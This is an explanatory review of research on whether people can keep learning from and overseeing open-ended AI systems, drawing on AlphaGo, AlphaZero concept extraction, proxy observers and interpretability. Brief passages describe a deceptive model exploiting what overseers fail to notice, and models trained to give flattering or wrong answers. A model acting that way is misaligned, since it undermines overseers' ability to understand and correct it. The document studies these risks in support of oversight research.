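# Keeping what open-ended AI produces understandable and learnable by people

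## What it means for people to keep learning from an open-ended system

An open-ended AI system keeps producing new artifacts, such as strategies, programs, proofs or designs, that an observer can learn from. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce in software the way biological evolution keeps inventing. It has since spread to mainstream machine learning, where it could lead to systems that discover things that weren't in their training data. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, formally defines open-endedness and argues that an open-ended system is worth building only if people can keep understanding and learning from what it produces.

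### AlphaGo and its students

Their first example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, describes how it learned. AlphaGo first picked up plausible moves from the games of human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced whatever won. In this second stage, called self-play, the opponent improves whenever the program does, so there is always something left to beat. In March 2016 AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it played the now famous Move 37, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play without any human games, and after three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games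 to 0.

The artifacts here are policies, each a rule the program uses to choose a move in any position. Training produces a long series of them. Later policies choose winning moves that a professional would rarely consider. Professionals can study those moves and improve, but further training then produces a policy that beats the improved professionals too.

Hughes and colleagues write that humans raise their win rate against AlphaGo by studying its play, citing *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). That study does show professionals improving, but it measured the quality of their moves rather than win rates against AlphaGo. It used a later program, KataGo, to estimate how far each of 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021 fell short of the program's own choice. Move quality hardly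 changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Copying cannot fully explain the rise, because quality also improved among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game differs from all recorded sequences.

So professionals did learn, but they have not caught up. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game he had five hours while the program had twenty seconds a move, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report.

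A gap of that size does no harm in Go, but Hughes and colleagues worry about the same gap in systems that matter more. They argue that people need at least a partial grasp of why an open-ended system's new artifacts are significant in order to oversee and direct it. As the artifacts grow more complex, that grasp weakens until people can no longer give informed guidance. At that point, they add, the system has also stopped being open-ended for them, because they can no longer learn from it. On this view, losing understanding makes the system both less safe and less useful.

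### The definition

The definition needs an observer, meaning whoever watches the artifacts and tries to predict the next ones. Write loss(t, T) for how wrong the observer's forecast of artifact number T is after seeing only the first t artifacts, and E for the average over whatever chance is involved. A system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold. Novelty requires that for every t and every T > t there is some T′ > T with

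E[loss(t, T′)] > E[loss(t, T)].

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artifact, and a harder one to predict lies somewhere beyond it. Learnability requires that whenever T > t′ > t,

E[loss(t, T)] > E[loss(t′, T)].

Here the future artifact stays fixed, and the observer predicts it better after seeing more of the earlier artifacts.

Two noisy televisions show why both conditions are needed. The first shows uniform random static. Once an observer has learned the statistics of the static, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the television is no longer novel. The second occasionally switches to an arbitrary new channel of noise. Each switch brings something new, but past channels carry no information about the next one, so watching longer doesn't help the observer predict it, and the television isn't learnable.

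Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds every design novel but can learn nothing from any of them. A student of aerospace engineering also finds them novel, and can work out the principles behind them. A superintelligent alien would understand them all but might find nothing new. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student.

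### Learnable and still out of reach

Learnability does not guarantee that people keep up, as the following example shows. It is invented, not taken from Hughes and colleagues. Suppose loss(t, T) = 2T − t. For a frozen observer, the loss rises with T, so novelty holds. For a fixed artifact, the loss falls by one with each further artifact seen, so learnability also holds. The system therefore meets the definition of open-ended for this observer forever. The last column gives the loss just before each artifact arrives, when the observer has seen everything that came earlier.

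| Artifact T | Loss after 1 seen | Loss after 2 seen | Loss after 3 seen | Loss just before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

That last figure, loss(T − 1, T), is always T + 1. The observer learns from every artifact but is still worse prepared for each new one than for the one before. If the loss were T − t instead, both conditions would still hold, but the figure would stay at 1. Both systems therefore meet the formal definition, although the difference between them matters greatly to someone responsible for oversight. For people to keep up, loss(T − 1, T) must also stay low enough for the observer to do the job.

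A limit on the observer's memory can make learnability fail even when the system itself doesn't change. Suppose the observer in the example can remember only two artifacts, so that the loss becomes 2T − min(t, 2). For the fourth artifact, the losses after one, two and three artifacts are 7, 6 and 6. The definition requires the loss to strictly decrease with each additional artifact, and the third artifact doesn't reduce it, so the system is not learnable for this observer.

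Hughes and colleagues make the same point with the example of a person reading Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order, from simple to hard. For a long while each article helps with later ones, and every so often a more surprising one turns up. Then the reader's memory fills, and they start to forget older articles. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, however much else they have read. People have dealt with this limit through compression, replacing many separate facts with a good theory. Similarly, an observer with two slots in memory could keep improving if one of them held a rule that covered many artifacts. Hughes and colleagues also offer a version of their definition based on compression, and conjecture that it is equivalent to the first under suitable conditions. In this version, novelty means that later artifacts take more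 bits to describe given a fixed history, and learnability means that a longer history shortens the description of any given artifact.

### What an evaluator has to decide

Whether a system is learnable has no answer until someone fixes the observer, the time horizon and the loss.

Whether people can keep learning from a system depends most on who is observing it. In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi from their rules alone. An average Go player finds its policies novel earlier in training than an expert does, and at some point can no longer work out how to improve by studying them, while the expert still can. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never find any of the policies novel. But more skilled observers do not always learn more. Choi (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that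 Go professionals at every level learned from AI, with larger marginal gains for the less skilled and greater improvement among the young and in countries with more exposure to AI. Because the study covers only professionals, it doesn't test the claim about average players, but it does mean that testing only champions could give the wrong picture even of experts.

The definition also allows the observer to be a group. A research community can divide the work so that somebody follows each part while nobody follows the whole. The community may then meet the learnability condition but still fail at oversight if the people who make decisions cannot draw on the people who understand the system. A person with an AI assistant may forecast very well when the person alone could not, but the result then depends on whether the assistant is trustworthy, which oversight was partly supposed to establish.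 AI systems can also be observers, and one with a larger memory may continue to find a system open-ended long after people can no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues hold that the human observer must come first for safety.

Nobody observes a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent trained across a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the richness of the tasks and the agent's network was limited. AdA reached its limit before the observer did, whereas in the Wikipedia case the reader reached a limit first. An evaluator who stops after a month will miss either kind of failure if it occurs in the second month.

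The loss decides which features of an artifact count. Hughes and colleagues say it reflects the observer's interests. For example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers ignores the typeface and tries to predict the method. They require the loss to be set in advance, without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and score something of its own making. Their AlphaGo example is looser than their definition, which uses a single measure for novelty and learnability. In the example, they judge novelty by how improbable the moves look to professionals and learnability by whether professionals win more often. The choice of loss also matters for safety, because someone can learn to predict an aircraft's range without learning how its wing fails.

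People will also sometimes break the strict rule because they have a bad day or misread an example, so Hughes and colleagues suggest a softer condition, in which a longer history only has to be likely to improve the forecast. To measure this, they propose asking people directly, using language models as judges, or fitting a model that learns as the artifacts come in. Only the first of these methods observes people. Using a language model as a judge measures what a language model can learn, and whether that tracks human learning is an open question in each new domain.

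### Does losing the thread mean losing control?

If people can no longer learn from a system, it is by definition no longer open-ended for them, but this alone does not imply any harm. The argument that unlearnable artifacts make a system unsafe also depends on the claim that people cannot oversee the system if they do not understand its artifacts, which needs its own support.

The argument of Hughes and colleagues is weakest where people have another way to check what a system produces. Anyone who can count territory can tell who won a game of Go, and a computer can verify a formal proof that no mathematician yet understands. In such cases people can accept or reject an artifact without having learned from it. Steering the system is harder, because people can't use a pass-or-fail check to decide which of a thousand valid theorems to pursue, or to predict whether a working program will cause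 trouble in cases the tests didn't cover. Where no independent check exists, overseers have to rely mostly on understanding, and there the argument seems right.

Learnability is also not enough to make a system safe. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the same definition. They point out that novelty alone means some later artifact will be harder to predict, whatever an observer knows today, so a judgement that the system's output is safe may not hold later. In their notation, an artifact at time t′ may fall below an acceptable level of estimated risk while one at a later time t* exceeds it. This is true however well the observer learns. They also note that novelty can arrive faster than society can interpret it, and that both the volume and the difficulty of the output limit human oversight.

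A further gap, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, is that novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a system has explored the whole problem. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero at Go and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Self-play had not covered these strategies, so a person who had mastered everything the program ever showed could still have missed this weakness.

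### Predicting is not the same as understanding

The definition measures learning by prediction, but a person can predict a move without knowing its purpose. A player who has seen a program answer a corner pattern the same way fifty times will expect that answer again. If the surrounding position changes so that the answer becomes a blunder, the player may not notice, and an overseer needs to notice such mistakes.

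Go offers some evidence that the difference is real. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, followed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. For each move they computed the gap between the win probability after the program's choice and after the human's. From March 2016 professionals could study AlphaGo's moves, but this taught them little, and the gap narrowed very slightly. From October 2017 they had open-source programs such as Leela Zero, which displayed the estimated chance of winning in any position and the replies the program expected to each alternative. The gap then shrank by much more, mostly in the first fifty moves. Shin and his co-authors conclude that people need to see the reasoning as well as the action. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the same release also let every player query a superhuman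 program at home about any position, as often as they liked.

Professional Go players still seem to imitate AI moves without fully understanding them. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train daily by replicating the moves a program suggests, and puts Shin Jin-seo's rate of agreement with the AI at over 37%. Yet leading players, including Shin, do not understand all of its moves, according to a magazine report by Michelle Kim that towforce (2026), in *Article*, quotes on a chess forum. This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with the rest. Agreement rates are also a poor measure of imitation, because in the 2023 study about 40% of professional moves since 1950 matched KataGo's choice, and most of those years came before strong programs existed.

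In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a related objection that a stream of novel and learnable artifacts need not contain information that improves anyone's performance. They instead measure the least information about an environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call the environment open-ended if that amount can keep growing in proportion to time. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among a fixed number of options, each with an exact payoff between 0 and 1. A single try reveals one payoff to infinitely many decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information, but naming the best of N options never takes more than log N, so nearly everything the agent learns is useless to it. The same concern applies to a person studying a machine, though Zhu and Van Roy are writing about an agent exploring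 an environment. A test of whether people are keeping up should measure what they can now do, for instance on problems they haven't seen, as researchers have done with chess grandmasters and AlphaZero.

### Two remedies

Hughes and colleagues name two ways to keep people in the loop. One is to let the system produce what it will and apply interpretability afterwards, explaining its policies by examining their internal workings or their behaviour. They expected this to take formidable effort in every new domain with the methods of 2024. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) had already explained that an open-ended search may invent architectures that existing tools do not fit, and that neuroscience has yet to reverse-engineer the brain, which is itself a product of evolution's search. Both groups therefore look to AI systems to produce the explanations,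 but the explainer has to improve as fast as the system it explains. Hughes and colleagues concede that a tool able to do so indefinitely would be what the physicist David Deutsch calls a universal explainer, which is a very ambitious requirement for safety.

The other remedy is to design the system so that explanation comes with the artifacts, for example by favouring results that people can interpret or by making it the system's goal to teach them. Hughes and colleagues point to early work on training models to report what they implicitly know, and on debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Sheth and colleagues suggest a cruder method, a limit on how much complexity or novelty each artifact may add to the last. In the invented example above, this limit would aim to bring the loss down from 2T − t to something nearer T − t. It would also slow the system down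 and might rule out some discoveries. Interpreting artifacts after the fact avoids these drawbacks, but it leaves people trying to catch up with artifacts that nobody designed for them to understand.

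## Extracting what a system has learned and testing whether people can learn it

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero's chess network after it had been trained and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many close matches between human concepts and the network's internal representations, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the network that people don't already know. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another and that helps the recipient solve a task it has not seen.

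### How the extraction works

The method starts from positions that AlphaZero learned to handle late in training. Schut and colleagues took two versions of the program whose playing strength differed by 75 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 61% of the available points. From AlphaZero's games, they kept the positions where the two versions preferred different moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, reports 3,974 such positions from 1,308 games.

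AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through a tree of possible continuations, so each position comes with a line of play that the program settled on and others that it rejected. The next step is to find a pattern inside the network that tells them apart. Let z⁺(t) stand for the activations, the values of the network's internal units, after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) for the activations after t moves of a rejected one. A concept vector v gives a weight to every unit in one layer. The method looks for the v with the smallest total of absolute weights such that

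v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to the end of the line.

When a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the total small pushes most weights to zero, so the vector depends on few units. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is better only than nearby ones. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version has to rule that out, for instance by requiring a positive margin.

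In an invented example, a network has three units. Their activations are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 0) along the chosen line, and (4, 1, 1) and then (3, 2, 1) along the rejected line. The weights (0, 1, 0) score the chosen line 5 and then 4, and the rejected line 1 and then 2, so the middle unit alone separates the lines by at least 2 at each step. The weights (−1, 1, −1) also do this, but their absolute values add up to 3 instead of 1, so the method would choose the simpler (0, 1, 0) over them.

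Schut and colleagues searched two layers of 16,384 units each. They picked these layers by counting how many independent directions the network's activations span for human games and for AlphaZero's games. The counts were 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's in one layer, and 6,544 and 6,771 in the other. The raw board positions showed no such gap, so the difference doesn't simply come from AlphaZero reaching more varied positions.

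Chess players can't use a list of weights, so the method also looks for prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. In one prototype, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue attacking the weakened Black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

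Many candidate vectors fit only a single position or describe something people already know. To remove them, Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept would help a machine student. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. They used the latest version that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. A comparison student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved significantly less. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play would have.

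This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues report that figure for the 20% requirement, so we can't tell from it how many concepts lacked a suitable student and how many had one that failed to learn.

The novelty filter then tries to rebuild each surviving vector, once from the main directions in human games and once from those in AlphaZero's games. A concept passes if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error, no matter how many directions are used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teaching test and about 17 would pass both. The filter compares concepts with the games people have played rather than with what they know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass as new.

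### Four champions and 13 concepts

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, without names or descriptions. In phase 1 they solved four puzzles per concept, which set a baseline. In phase 2 they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and in phase 3 they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to phases. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues add that the players worked at home, with two hours for phase 1, one for phase 2 and two for phase 3, and that a right move with wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

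| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In the preprint, the fourth player finishes on 44%, which is 7 of 16 puzzles. The published version still lists that player's gain as 6 percentage points, which also fits 16 puzzles. One puzzle more or less would hardly change the total.

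One grandmaster went from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on one concept. In a phase 1 puzzle for that concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5 (9.Bg5), provoking Black to attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened the shelter around Black's king. This matters a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White stands better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn is on h6, but is lost if it isn't.

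In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares a pawn sacrifice close to its own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against weaknesses to reach long-term goals. That description would also fit much other strong chess. Their graph of how concepts relate links this one to familiar ideas such as gaining space and recapturing pieces. The player may therefore have learned something that nobody can yet put into words.

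A grandmaster in the preprint did not learn another concept, finding the pawn move 33.g4 in one of its puzzles but missing 18.a4 in another. Players this strong can find a single move by calculation, so one success is weak evidence that they have grasped the idea behind it.

### Did they learn the concepts?

Unlike the machine student, the grandmasters had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. This is a serious possibility because they chose positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The natural move in such positions is often wrong, and a player who has just studied a dozen of their solutions may have learned only to distrust it. They reply that top players look for non-obvious ideas all the time, which is plausible, but their results with the machine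 student give some reason for caution. Training on a concept's prototypes also improved its play in random positions, and by more than training on random positions did, so some of what the student learned from prototypes seems to be general.

The evidence is also weaker than the published analysis suggests. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number scores with that split and average can't produce one below about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. A cruder check uses only the ten concepts where the score changed. If each had an even chance of going up or down, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of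 concept, which seems right.

"Correct" here means agreeing with AlphaZero, so a player gets no credit for finding a different move of equal strength but gets a point for making the same mistake as AlphaZero. The players ranked in the top 0.004% worldwide. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only people at the frontier could absorb such ideas, and note that others might need a different kind of teaching. This matters a lot for oversight, since few fields can spare their four best people to study one system.

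A stronger test would copy the design used for the machine student. Half the players would study concept A and half concept B, and everyone would then solve puzzles on both. If the players who studied A improve equally on both concepts, they have learned to look for strange moves, whereas if they improve only on A, they have learned the concept. Several players would need to study each concept. In the existing design every grandmaster had a different set, so the player's ability can't be separated from the concept's difficulty. To catch players who had only memorised a pattern, the test should also include positions that resemble a prototype but where the plan fails, such as the queen sacrifice without the pawn on h6. If players finished the games against a strong program, the results would not depend on AlphaZero's evaluations, and a retest some weeks later would show whether the knowledge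 lasts.

### Learning without extraction

People also learn from superhuman systems without anyone examining the network, as the Go professionals show. Their moves became more novel too, though Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new open-source programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that amateurs have also noticeably improved with AI tutors.

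Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran an experiment with the kind of comparison group that the chess study lacks. They paid 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. Taking the best available link at each step earns at most 2,000 points. A player who accepts three early losses of 50 can reach the 400-point links and take seven of them, for a total of 2,650. A learning algorithm found this strategy in under five minutes of training.

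The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first-generation players were trained algorithms. Players in later generations saw the scores of five predecessors, chose one to learn from, then watched and repeated that player's moves before solving new networks alone. They knew that some predecessors might be machines, but not which ones.

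Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines. It survived in every generation in nine of these populations and died out in the other six. In each later generation of the mixed populations, roughly 30% to 50% of players described the deliberate losses when writing about their approach, although they knew that nobody would pass these notes on. The mixed populations' average lead over the human-only populations shrank from about 405 points in the first generation to learn from machines to 229 in the last.

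So ordinary people can learn a machine's discovery, use it on new problems and pass it on, and many can say what it is. But the strategy fits in one sentence, and the experimenters had to tune the task to get this result. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* that in pilot experiments people found simple strategies without help and could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. Learners also used scores to decide whom to copy, and 87% of them chose the highest scorer they could see. They would not have that guide where nobody can score the artifacts. An earlier experiment, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, found that adding an algorithm had only a temporary benefit, and that people copied the algorithm less often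 than they copied humans who had done about equally well.

### Repeating the work elsewhere

Familiar concepts may be a poor guide to the parts of a network most likely to contain new ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a 270-million-parameter chess model that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from the model's activations whether a position contains a concept. The best probes were right up to about 85% of the time in early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would give 50% if both answers were equally common.

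Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model drifts away from human thinking as it gets closer to choosing a move. The probes' failures in later layers don't fully support this, because those layers may hold the concepts in a form the probes can't read. They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and took a drop of 10–20% as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. Their detailed results show smaller drops, between about 1.5 and 12 percentage points. Part of the drop may also come from the probes rather than the model, since the probes were trained only on ordinary chess. Still, Schut and colleagues took their new concepts from late layers of AlphaZero. If human concepts are also harder to detect in those layers, anyone trying to describe a new concept found there will have fewer known ideas nearby to describe it with.

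Much of the chess procedure is already automated interpretability, since finding vectors, choosing prototypes and applying both filters need no human labels. Teaching and testing people is still slow. Four champions worked five hours each and covered 13 concepts between them, which is about an hour and a half per concept, with only one person's result for each. At that rate, 1,000 concepts that passed the filters would take about 1,500 hours of champions' time, and an open-ended system would keep producing more in the meantime.

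The automated part also relies on things that chess provides: a search tree with rejected lines, earlier versions of the program to act as students, a large record of human games, and puzzles with a best move. A theorem prover that searches for proofs might provide most of these. A model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence doesn't make a series of moves, so it has no rejected lines, and researchers would have to find something else to compare.

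Outside games, there is much less evidence that people learn new ideas this way. Schut and colleagues note that researchers have applied concept-based explanations widely in science and medicine, but these typically explain a model using concepts people already know. Brinkmann and colleagues call games a rare example of machine discoveries shaping how people solve problems. They contrast games with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which predicts them better than people can but has not given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. They class AlphaFold as an unlearnable discovery, which goes too far because the absence of new intuitions so far doesn't show that nobody could acquire them. To find out, researchers would have to extract a candidate rule from the model, teach it to biologists, and check whether they predict the structures of unfamiliar proteins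 better than colleagues who studied random examples.

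## Building systems that explain and teach as they produce

Teaching champions one concept at a time is too slow for a system that produces continuously. Designers can instead build the system so that people can understand its artifacts from the start. Most methods for doing this substitute a model for a person at some step, and they often fail at that step.

### Steering with a proxy observer

Hughes and colleagues suggest placing a proxy observer inside the system, a model that stands in for people and steers production towards artifacts people would find novel and learnable. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) built an early version, *OMNI*, which chooses training tasks for a game-playing agent. The agent could practise endless tasks, but most of those it can learn are trivial variations on ones it already knows.

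OMNI first measures learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on a task has changed recently. It keeps two running averages of the success rate, one slower than the other, and gives a task more weight the further apart they are. Tasks that the agent always fails or mastered long ago get little weight. A language model then reads a list of what the agent does well and marks other tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

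Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. If all 105 learnable tasks showed equal learning progress, the interesting ones would get 14% of the practice without the language model and over 99% with it. In the experiment, the agent learned 14 of the interesting tasks with the full method, 9 with learning progress alone and 3 when it practised tasks at random.

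This is a large gain for the agent, but we learn little from it about people. Zhang and colleagues decided for themselves which tasks were interesting, the boring ones were easy to spot, and the learning progress was the agent's own. A later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model compare each new task with the most similar ones in an archive to judge whether the task is interestingly new. Neither version measures whether people can learn from what the agent does.

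Suppose a proxy did judge learnability but learned faster than people. In the invented example from the first section, people's loss just before artifact T arrives is T + 1. If they can oversee the system only while that loss is 5 or less, they lose track at the fifth artifact. A proxy whose loss is T − t has a loss of 1 on every new artifact, so it would keep approving them forever. This is a prediction from the definition, not an experimental result.

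Some evidence suggests that proxies become less accurate on machine-made artifacts. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 people and 12 language models rate how interesting 18 mathematics problems written by people were. The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. This is about as good as could be expected, since the ratings from one half of the people accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's. When another 30 people rated problems written by language models, the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with theirs, which accounts for about 11% of the variation and was not statistically significant. The study's 360 ratings of these problems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result matters because an open-ended system would rely on its proxy to judge machine-made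 material.

The models' ratings of interest also tracked their ratings of difficulty too closely. The squared correlation between the two was 0.9 or more for the reasoning models, compared with an average of 0.47 for people. A proxy that rated problems this way would favour ever harder ones, making it more difficult for people to keep up.

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what people find interesting to develop faults once a system optimises against it, and propose updating it with human feedback. To keep artifacts learnable, that feedback would have to come from regular tests of what people can do rather than from ratings of interest alone, because people can be fascinated by things they don't understand. Production would have to slow down whenever the model predicted higher scores than people achieved.

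### Making the model a teacher

A language model can also adapt its explanations to the person it is talking to. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, give this approach three properties:

- The model takes the initiative, for example by clarifying something before the person asks.
- The explanation develops over a conversation of many turns.
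- Each side builds a mental model of the other. The model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, while the person learns how the model works.

Their hypothetical example is a chess tutor, a version of AlphaZero based on a language model. By talking to a player, it learns that they understand sacrifices but struggle with complex positional play. It then introduces a new concept under a made-up name, super_chess_37, and designs puzzles at the edge of the player's ability. The tutor also answers questions, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only positions and solutions.

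The example leaves out a difficult step. AlphaZero's network doesn't use language, so someone would have to connect it to a model that does, and that model might produce plausible explanations of the moves that don't describe the concepts behind them. A player could learn those explanations and still misjudge the next position.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, since a conversation covers only what one side thinks to bring up. They therefore consider direct inspection of a model's internals better suited to high-stakes safety work. A deceptive model that can accurately judge what someone understands could also predict which errors that person is likely to miss. As a partial answer, they propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while altering its internal components and look for contradictions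 between its account and what they observe. This would work only to the extent that the researchers can interpret the parts they alter.

Evaluation is hard because the person's replies determine what the model explains next. No two people receive the same explanation, so researchers struggle to repeat a session or isolate what made it work. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for the person, but this brings back the problems of using a proxy. These difficulties mostly affect finding out why the teaching worked. Researchers could still test whether it worked by randomly assigning people to the tutor or to a written explanation, then giving everyone the same new problems to solve alone.

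### Words for machine concepts

The made-up name in the chess example comes from a separate proposal. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models divide up the world differently, so familiar words give a false impression of what a model has learned. In 2017, for instance, OpenAI researchers found one unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. The label suggests the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment. The three researchers would write sentiment with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the model's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out. They also want new words to be general enough to reuse, specific enough to be informative, and easy to combine with other words.

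One objection is that a longer description in ordinary language would work as well as a new word. They accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that anyone understands them. They say themselves that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

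*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can explain a new word. The researchers added the word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google language model, and gave it an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. Each training example was a question followed by a request that used the word, such as "Give me a [new word] answer", with one response that showed the word's intended concept and one typical of the model's normal behaviour. Training on 2,100 examples changed only the new word's embedding.

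The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word and had it fill in a questionnaire about what such answers are like. A second model condensed the questionnaire answers into a long definition. To test a synonym or definition, the researchers used it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples.

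| Concept | New word | Long definition | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long definitions often work nearly as well as the word, although Gemma never saw a description of any concept during training. But a definition can pass this test and still mislead a person. The definition for wrong answers describes random words or strings of characters, misspellings and a tone that may be "overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused". It scored 127% because it made Gemma's answers worse than the training examples, which a stronger model had written to be incorrect. Someone who read the definition would expect gibberish and might not look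 for mistakes in fluent answers.

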